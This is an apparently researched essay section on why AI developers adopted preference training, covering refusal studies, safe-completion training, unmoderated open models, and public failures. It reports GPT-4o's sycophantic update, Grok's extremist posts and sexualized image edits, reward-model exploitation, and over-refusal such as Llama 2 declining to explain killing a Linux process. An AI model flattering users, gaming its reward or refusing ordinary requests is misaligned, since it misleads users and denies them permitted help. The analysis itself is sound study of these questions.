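Refusing for lack of knowledge is a separate problem, but it shows how much users want to avoid an empty reply. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people each rate 18 answers to questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct and some were hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. In four of the five groups, the system also refused two or four of the questions, with or without a short explanation.

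Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then hallucinations, then refusals, although they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was about 0.75 points higher for correct answers than for hallucinations, and about 1.9 points higher for answers of either kind than for refusals.

Explaining refusals raised participants' satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused two questions. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants also rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

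The participants had no use for the answers, and someone who acts on a false answer may later wish the system had refused. But preference training usually relies on raters who also have little use for the answers. The InstructGPT raters likewise preferred RLHF answers to those of the supervised model, even though the supervised model made up facts less often. A developer that wants a model to admit ignorance may have to reward that behavior separately, because raters' immediate reactions discourage it.

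### Safe-completion training

OpenAI made partial help a goal of its safety training in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. That approach works poorly for "dual-use" requests, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose.

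OpenAI's o3, an earlier reasoning model, gave detailed calculations when a user asked in technical language how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It refused when the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious language. The refusal therefore gave little protection against anyone who could rephrase the question, and an innocent user who happened to use the wrong phrasing got no help.

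Safe-completion training begins with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of response. The model learns to answer harmless requests directly, to give only general guidance when the details would be dangerous, and to refuse with a reason and an alternative when even general guidance would break the rules. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score covers direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the user's goal. The safety score measures how well the answer follows OpenAI's written content policy, with larger deductions for more serious violations.

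Suppose dangerous instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe overview scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the overview. If the scores were added instead, the dangerous instructions would earn 1 and the flat refusal 1.1, so training would barely favor refusing over giving the instructions. With multiplication, helpfulness can't make up for a safety score of zero. Multiplication also rewards safe answers that are more helpful than "I can't help with that", the easy reply that made Anthropic's early assistants so evasive.

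To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, though those models differ in many other respects. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, drawn from ChatGPT traffic. The reviewers did not know which model had written each answer and did not see OpenAI's safety policy.

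| Reviewers' judgments | Smaller model, refusal training | Smaller model, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its counterpart | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Clearly unsafe answers fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half from o3 to GPT-5. Automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts showed similar trends, although the smaller safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity. On prompts related to biological weapons, both versions of the smaller model were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

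OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and some of the gain in automatically scored helpfulness follows from how it defined helpfulness. A flat refusal received the lowest score of 1, while a safe reply could earn 2 for safety education or 3 for a concrete alternative. The training rewarded the same kinds of help. The results from human reviewers are more convincing because the reviewers could apply their own standards. But they hadn't written the prompts, and a person who wanted the dangerous details might be less impressed by safer alternatives.

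OpenAI kept the safety requirement and redesigned the training to recover helpfulness within its policy. A company that wanted only satisfied users could have answered more of the requests that people vote for. OpenAI's choice is what the joint explanation predicts, since the company accepted some loss of helpfulness and worked to reduce it. A developer might make the same choice because it cared about harm for its own sake or because it worried about lawsuits or bad publicity. The method also dates from 2025, when OpenAI had a very large product to protect, so it is weaker evidence of why the company first adopted preference training.

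### Trust as a reason to choose a provider

Votes on single answers could fail to show whether users value a provider's overall safety. Arena voters can't reward a company for its reputation, because the site reveals the models' names only after they vote, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes. Researchers can ask users about trust directly in surveys.

Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited the participants through an online panel and weighted the results to match the population of AI users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Anthropic's Claude for 7%.

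The ranking by trust was different. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT and 66% trusted it more than Gemini. If trust determined which assistant people used, Claude should have had a much larger share of use. Its share was larger among programmers, at a third of coding tasks, but that could easily be because they liked its code.

Claude's trust ratings also don't seem to come from a general reputation for safety. Of the people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, only 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Among people who knew of ChatGPT or Gemini but didn't use them, the figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. The survey doesn't show whether using Claude increased people's trust in it or people who already trusted it were more likely to try it.

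Zou also estimated what users would pay for certain protections by having them choose between imaginary plans with different prices and features. On average, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and keeping their conversations out of training data at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, they valued avoiding human review at $15.24.

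This is the best sign in these studies that consumers would pay for a form of safety, but that form is protection of their own privacy. People also tend to spend more freely in hypothetical choices than with real money. More than 80% of participants said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote.

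In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant described researching the provider's privacy rules "from day one", while others were resigned or ambivalent. Users who research privacy rules might well reward a company for protecting their data, but that gives the company no particular reason to train its model to refuse dangerous requests.

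### Business buyers and people outside the conversation

The people in these studies mostly chose an answer or an assistant for themselves, but in many workplaces someone else chooses. Zou found that only 28% of people with a paid Microsoft Copilot plan paid for it themselves, while the rest had it through an employer or school. A manager choosing a customer-service bot may care much more about whether it will insult a customer than whether it will write a rude joke. These studies therefore don't test Kahn's argument that businesses care mainly about safety once a model is good enough.

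Companies can also give businesses and consumers different levels of moderation, so a consumer on a web chat page may not see the same refusals as a business using the API. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences between what models allowed through chat pages and through APIs, even when both supposedly offered the same model.

Refusals are also the form of harm reduction that users are most likely to notice and resent. Users have little reason to object when a model stops producing insults that nobody asked for. Pasch and Kireyev measured how much users dislike being denied something they requested. To test whether harmful output drives customers away, researchers would also need to measure how people react to offensive or dangerous answers they did not want.

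The largest group that user satisfaction leaves out is people outside the conversation, such as the neighbors of a user who wants a bomb, so it understates the value of refusing such requests. It may still describe a company's incentives fairly well, unless the company also suffers from the harm through lawsuits, regulation or the kind of public incident that has hurt sellers of AI before.

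## What developers released, with and without safety training

Some developers have released models trained to be helpful with little or no safety training, and others have changed or withdrawn models after public failures. A public failure can make a developer want to reduce harm even if its users never asked for it. These releases are only rough natural experiments, because a model without safety training usually also differs from its rivals in size, price and audience.

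### Zephyr

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, released Zephyr-7B in October 2023 (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *ZEPHYR*, 2023). The team started from Mistral 7B, an open base model from the French company Mistral AI. They fine-tuned it on conversations generated by GPT-3.5, then used direct preference optimization on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 64,000 prompts and four answers to each. GPT-4, rather than human raters, scored the answers on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the team used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They aimed to make the model helpful and did not consider safety.

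According to the model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, removing the "in-built alignment" of the datasets made the model more helpful and raised its score on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. The card warns that the model is therefore likely to produce problematic text when asked. It gives no figure for the effect of the removal alone.

Tunstall and colleagues describe filtering the GPT-3.5 conversations, not the comparisons. A model trained on all 1.47 million conversations tended to open its responses with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team filtered out such responses and kept about 200,000 conversations. At least some of what they removed was therefore disclaimers with no safety benefit. They don't report how many refusals of dangerous requests they also removed.

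The team also tested whether the comparisons were necessary. The table gives MT-Bench scores and win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then imitation of the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
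| Supervised fine-tuning, then one pass over the comparisons | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Released model, with three passes over the comparisons | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The third row is a control that the InstructGPT experiment lacked. It uses the same feedback prompts as the fourth row, but the model is trained only to imitate the best answers, with no rejected answers for comparison. Its scores fell, so Zephyr's improvement came from the comparisons and not just from more prompts. On AlpacaEval, one pass over the comparisons added less than half a point, well within the margin of error, while three passes added about five points.

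Zephyr had a tenth of the parameters of Meta's Llama 2 chat model and none of Meta's safety work. It scored higher on MT-Bench, 7.34 to 6.86, but slightly lower on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 scored the answers on both tests, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it favors long answers and models trained on its own output.

When Zephyr's developers asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one that requested the reader's bank details and added a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes. The version without preference training also complied, but without a disclaimer. The GPT-4 ratings used in preference training may have passed on a little of GPT-4's caution, although one sample is weak evidence for that.

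### Mistral's instruct models

Mistral AI had released Mistral 7B Instruct, its own chat version of the same base model, on September 27, 2023. The company's *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes it as a quick demonstration, fine-tuned on public instruction datasets, that "does not have any moderation mechanism". It was trained on instructions but not on preferences, so it can show whether people would use an assistant with little harm reduction, but not why a developer would collect preference comparisons.

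*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) cites a website where visitors chose between unlabeled answers from Mistral's model and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They chose Mistral's answers 5,020 times and Llama 2's 4,143 times, a 55% win rate for Mistral. Mistral also had the stronger base model, so the lack of safety training can't fully explain the result.

Mistral left safety to its customers. It published a short system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's messages, for the model to avoid harmful and unethical content. Jiang and colleagues report that with this prompt the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test, while its MT-Bench score dropped from 6.84 to 6.58. Using Llama 2's longer prompt instead lowered the Mistral model's score to 6.38. When the researchers asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), Mistral's model explained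 the command. Llama 2 with its own prompt refused on the grounds that harming processes is wrong, but it answered correctly without the prompt.

*XSTest* (2023) reports worse results for the same model. Without the prompt, it complied with most of the test's 200 unsafe requests, including those for drug recipes and instructions for violent assault. With the prompt, it refused far more of them, but it also refused more of the safe requests.

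The release drew criticism within days. In 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the safety researcher Paul Röttger, who had posted 178 questions and answers from the model, objected that Mistral had not even mentioned safety. Mistral added the statement about the missing moderation mechanism to its release page only after Röttger's post. It couldn't withdraw the base model, because it had distributed it through a torrent that anyone could keep sharing. 404 Media also found that the chatbot refused some requests, such as one about beating a spouse, but answered others that were just as bad. The refusals may have come from public instruction datasets, which often contain answers from safety-trained chatbots.

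Eleven weeks later Mistral made nearly the same choice, this time with preference training. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) announced Mixtral 8x7B Instruct on December 11. The model was trained with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization "for careful instruction following", and it scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, which Mistral described as comparable to GPT-3.5. The announcement warns that, without a moderating prompt, "the model will just follow whatever instructions are given". It adds that preference tuning could also be used to ban some outputs, so Mistral knew the method could reduce harm but used it only for helpfulness.

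Mistral's release of Mixtral 8x7B is the clearest commercial case for the helpfulness explanation. Mistral was also selling access to the model through its own API, so this wasn't just a research release. The release is evidence against the joint explanation in the market for developers, who can add their own prompt or filter, but it is much weaker evidence about the general public, who can't.

Mistral did add moderation to its consumer chatbot, Le Chat. It also offers customers the classifier that Le Chat uses, which sorts text into nine categories (Mistral AI, *Mistral Moderation API*, 2024). This complicates the joint explanation, because a company may need harm reduction before it can sell to the public but get it from a filter, in which case that need doesn't explain why the company adopted preference training.

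### Helpful-only models kept in the laboratory

Large laboratories also make models without safety training, but they keep them for testing. Evaluators can't measure how well a model could do a dangerous task if it refuses to help, so they need a version that will try. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Outside evaluators may test a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both.

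One such test measures whether a model could run an online influence campaign by itself. In July 2026, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of the ability needed, while the fully trained version refused to take part. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in a range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people.

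Anthropic doesn't sell a helpful-only model, although it presumably could. It also accepts a visible loss of usefulness in the models it sells. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has classifiers that detect dangerous requests in areas such as biology and hacking. Anthropic expects them to keep blocking some harmless requests, and chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. Vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but blocks fewer of these requests. A company indifferent to harm would have little reason to turn away legitimate customers. However, the extra restriction comes from classifiers around the model, not from preference training.

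No major developer seems to have done the reverse and released an assistant trained for harmlessness but not helpfulness. The closest example is a joke chatbot called Goody-2, which the art studio Brain put online in February 2024 and which treats every request as too dangerous to answer. Companies do use moderation classifiers, whose only benefit is safety, but they use them alongside a model that does something else. If developers had adopted preference training only to reduce harm, we would expect at least a few buyers for a safe assistant of limited use. The lack of buyers is weak evidence against that explanation, since even a company that cared only about safety would need a model that people wanted to use.

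### Withdrawals and repairs after public failures

Companies withdrew chatbots over harmful output well before preference training became common. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and shut it down within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. On November 15, 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Scientists quickly posted examples of its authoritative-sounding nonsense, including invented references, and Meta took the demo down two days after its release.

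OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two weeks after that. ChatGPT also invented facts, but it had been through preference training and safety work, and it became a huge success. The contrast with Galactica is weak evidence for the joint explanation because the two products had different purposes. Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, where made-up references are especially damaging, while ChatGPT was a general assistant that could do many more things. Meta later trained Llama 2 for both helpfulness and safety, and released it in July 2023. By then Meta could learn from both the embarrassment over Galactica and the success of ChatGPT, so the timing doesn't show which of them influenced its approach.

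Preference training was already standard by May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. It started publishing its prompts, required a review before employees could change them, and set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock.

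On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologized four days later. It attributed the behavior to an update that had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI removed the old code and rewrote the prompt. In January 2026, X limited image generation to paying subscribers after users had Grok alter photographs of real women and children to undress or sexualize them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and X then barred edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

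In all three cases, the announced changes were to prompts, access rules and filters. Microsoft also capped conversation length when Bing Chat produced inappropriate replies in 2023. A company facing a scandal needs a fix it can make within hours, and retraining a model takes longer. xAI may also have adjusted Grok's training without announcing it, but the public record suggests that companies respond to scandals with the quickest available way to reduce harm, which is rarely preference training.

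The scandals did not drive every customer away. On July 14, 2025, six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Officials had presumably been preparing the contract for some time, so the announcement shows only that the posts were not enough to stop it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure came from giving users more of what they approved of. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

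ChatGPT's training combined reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's written rules and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 60% the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

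The checks before launch relied on much the same kind of approval. A small group of users tried the update, and their ratings and usage looked good. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

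By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking future launches over problems such as deception and hallucination, even when users' ratings were good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

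The users in the trial were judging single answers, or a few days of them. A person told that a bad business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up at once and regret it months later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That plan would make sense even for a company that cared only about its product. In its later account, OpenAI also raised mental health and emotional dependence as safety concerns. Because flattery makes an assistant both less useful and more dangerous, the rollback fits the helpfulness explanation about as well as the joint one. But it rules out the simplest version of the helpfulness explanation, in which a company releases whatever users rate highest.

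Sycophancy can also appear when nobody rewards it on purpose. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the training of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 3's preference data includes 125,000 pairs in which the chosen answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. No one compared the two answers, because the larger model's was assumed to be better. After direct preference optimization, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 wrongly sided with users more than twice as often as before, and the rate stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on pairs that GPT had judged produced less sycophancy than training only on the large-and-small pairs.

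### Rewards that a program can check

Developers have since widely adopted another training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. This method had no safety purpose. OpenAI and the Allen Institute used reinforcement learning to train o1 and Tülu 3 for reasoning in 2024, but the method spread most quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe and model weights in January 2025.

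*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained directly from a base model without example answers or preference data. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program scored them for correctness and for following the required format, and the algorithm then compared each score with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

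If 4 of 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely. On problems from the AIME math competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek did not use a reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit reward models during long training, and that retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing. A math answer is right or wrong no matter how confident it sounds, so the model has less to exploit.

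R1-Zero is a useful natural experiment because DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks but without preference training. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek gave these problems as its reasons for building R1, and all of them concern usefulness. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language because people prefer readable text, even though this slightly lowered the model's performance, a small alignment tax.

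The final stage of R1's training also aimed at harmlessness. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 response pairs judged by its own earlier model, and a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. It used these rewards, and the general requests they applied to, only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. More steps with the preference reward could lead the model to exploit it.

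The rapid spread of verifiable rewards shows that developers will adopt an expensive training method for capability alone. This makes it more plausible that they adopted preference training for helpfulness, since usefulness would have been reason enough in 2022 as well, but it doesn't show that usefulness was their reason. Verifiable rewards may also have been easier to justify, because a gain in math scores is easier to demonstrate than a gain in how much people like an answer.

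### Preference training in the pipelines of 2026

Verifiable rewards have replaced only part of preference training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained in that order. Anthropic still hires crowd workers for "preference selection", alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

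*Limite 1B* (2026) describes one pass of direct preference optimization on a small model, with 140 updates of 128 pairs each (17,920 pairs in all). The developers present their whole pipeline, including this preference training, as a way to push the model's capability as far as they can.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that developers of reasoning models and software agents often skip preference training. But they usually start with a model that another developer has already trained to follow instructions, often with preference comparisons. A count of the developers who run preference training themselves would therefore understate how many depend on it.

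### Imitation, cheap tools, law and secrecy

Some developers probably adopted preference training because OpenAI had. Tunstall and colleagues modeled their training stages on InstructGPT's, and the tests they used favored models that resembled OpenAI's. AlpacaEval, for instance, uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of an OpenAI model. A developer that wanted to rank higher on such a leaderboard had good reason to copy OpenAI's methods, whether or not its own users would have noticed the difference.

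Preference training also became very cheap to copy. Zephyr's training used free software and public data, and a typical run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, which would cost $64 to $128 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. In December 2023 Argilla, which makes tools for preparing training data, applied direct preference optimization to Mixtral Instruct with a cleaned-up version of the same dataset. By December 26 its model led its category on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Because the cost was so low, late adoption is weak evidence of how much developers wanted either helpfulness or harm reduction. The decisions of OpenAI and Anthropic are stronger evidence, because in 2022 they had to pay people for their comparisons.

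Legal duties make developers' motives harder to infer from recent releases than from early ones. Anthropic's system card refers to a framework for complying with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose requirements took effect in 2025 and 2026. Those rules can't explain choices companies made in 2022. But China has regulated the content of public chatbots since August 2023, so DeepSeek may have had a legal reason for its 106,000 safety prompts.

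Commercial secrecy limits all of these comparisons. Anthropic's system card is more than 200 pages long but describes the training after pretraining in a few sentences, and it doesn't give the number of preference comparisons used for helpfulness or for harm reduction. Mistral did not publish the preference data behind Mixtral Instruct. Outsiders can usually tell that a company left out safety training only when the company admits it, and Mistral first admitted this after a researcher had posted the model's answers.

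## What the inventors and developers said about their reasons

Companies publish little about how they train their models, but several people who developed RLHF have explained publicly why they did it and how much they think it mattered commercially. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, has given the fullest account. His reasons had little to do with helpfulness or harmlessness as researchers now measure them.

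### Why Christiano built it

In January 2023 Christiano published an essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defending his work against other alignment researchers who thought it had done more harm than good. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the actions they judged to be good. He also expected this approach to run into trouble eventually, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and because a capable system might behave well until it could gain by misbehaving, when it would be too late for anyone to correct it.

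Christiano wanted to work on those later problems, using methods such as iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on human judgments was too expensive to be practical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong afterwards. He built RLHF partly to overcome that objection.

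Christiano first considered using a computer program instead of human judges. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that real people would make a more convincing demonstration. A language model prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI to fine-tune language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Irving also saw RLHF as a first step, in his case toward "debate", where AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which polished the method until it "seemed to be production-ready". Some team members began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT.

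The harm Christiano worried about was therefore people losing control of much more capable systems, which a lower toxicity score for GPT-3 would not have addressed. His reasons would have held even if no customer had liked the results. They explain why the method existed by 2020, but he says much less about why his colleagues then put it into production.

### A dispute about revenue

Christiano's critics argued that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that training on example answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He said RLHF would matter more as models improved, but that other people would have adopted it by then anyway.

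If Christiano was right that the gains in helpfulness barely affected revenue, they can't have been the commercial reason that OpenAI, the first company to adopt RLHF, used it in 2022. A better explanation would be that several researchers there wanted to work on it for other reasons. But Christiano predicted that later companies would adopt RLHF for ordinary commercial reasons, once it "mattered".

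Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, replied that he was "very confused" by the claim about revenue. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. As he recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, Christiano had answered that if there were such an obstacle, people focused on AI's capabilities would already be working on removing it. Habryka's best guess was that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of that effect was due to RLHF.

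Christiano first called the figure unreasonable, but it turned out not to be the real disagreement. Habryka estimated all investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year and that the success of particular products explained half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower pool of money, and he said he could probably agree once he saw that Habryka meant an increase of 2% to 5% in a very broad total.

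Habryka and Christiano still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF. Habryka put the share at half or more, which would be at least $5 billion by his figures. Christiano thought the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained the model to imitate good dialogues.

All of these numbers are guesses, and both men had something at stake, since Christiano was defending years of his own work and Habryka was defending a prediction. Their arguments about what ChatGPT changed are more useful than the dollar figures because other evidence can help test them.

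### What else separated ChatGPT from GPT-3

Habryka's statement that RLHF was nearly the only difference is wrong as stated, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer and stronger base model. The fairer comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which shared that newer base, according to a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. OpenAI trained the first to imitate highly rated answers and the second with RLHF. Christiano called the difference between them modest, which fits Scale's mixed test results. Another commenter, who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a big jump in quality from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one from that to text-davinci-003.

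A few commenters considered even text-davinci-002's training a kind of reinforcement learning, because it also relied on people's ratings. The comparison can therefore show that OpenAI might have managed without a reward model, but not that it could have managed without people's judgments of the model's own answers. InstructGPT's supervised baseline, which mostly imitated answers that contractors had written, lost 73% of its comparisons with the RLHF model, so it is hard to say that it worked nearly as well.

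John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, took a position between the two when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in May 2024. Patel asked whether an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning it. Schulman thought they could have come "pretty close" without reinforcement learning, but not with a single round of training on answers written by people. A model has trouble fitting even good human-written answers perfectly, because it may not have been able to produce them itself. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own output, a process that Schulman said "looks a bit more like RL". His answer supports Christiano on the algorithm, but suggests that the alternative would take more work than it might seem.

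Christiano thought other changes mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with the public, who could easily try it, whereas it had sold its earlier models mainly to developers. People also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, so many of them discovered it all at once. A commenter disagreed, saying they had tested text-davinci-002 on dialogue and found it unimpressive, but found ChatGPT better within hours of its release.

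Schulman's account suggests that the chat format itself improved the models. The older instruction-following models had a vaguely defined task, something like completing a text in a helpful way, which confused both the models and the people rating them. Raters already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so their chat data was more consistent and the model's personality became more coherent. Better data from raters would also have improved a model trained by imitation, so part of the apparent effect of RLHF may come from the format.

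OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a breakthrough. In Heaven's March 2023 interview with the developers, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, the researcher Liam Fedus recalled that the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". According to a report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and it reached a million users in five days. If RLHF removed a commercial obstacle, hardly anyone at OpenAI seems to have known how large it was, so the size of ChatGPT's success can't have been the reason the company adopted the method.

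The last difference between the models is their underlying strength. Habryka believed that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because developers couldn't stop them from making controversial remarks, and that RLHF made it much easier to prevent such remarks. Christiano replied that the earlier models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. Habryka's explanation fits Tay, which Microsoft withdrew because of what it posted. Christiano's fits Google's Meena and LaMDA, which were good at playing a character but, as Schulman put it, couldn't help anyone "refactor my code".

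The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* in effect supports Habryka's view, attributing the different outcomes of Galactica and ChatGPT to human feedback. But the feedback it describes includes examples written by hand, so the article doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation.

### Whether others would have done it

Christiano's claim that other people would have adopted RLHF anyway is harder to check than his claim about revenue. His main example was Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who moved to language models after GPT-3. Christiano thought Schulman would have built the same thing or something as good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it sped up commercialization. Christiano doubted this because Schulman "wants to make useful stuff".

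In the interview with Patel, Schulman confirms that GPT-3 changed his direction. He says he wanted models that were easier to prompt, and was excited when the chat model turned out to be good at helping with code and better at knowing its own limits. These are reasons a product developer would give, though Patel was asking about the product.

Habryka said he would be more convinced if laboratories without ties to Christiano had set up RLHF teams. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF by September 2022, but Irving helped lead that project, so it isn't an independent case either. Nearly everyone who used RLHF on large language models before ChatGPT had learned it from the same small circle. After ChatGPT, RLHF spread far beyond that circle, as Christiano had predicted, but by then everyone had seen it succeed,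 so it remains unknown what other companies would have done without that example.

### Bing Chat

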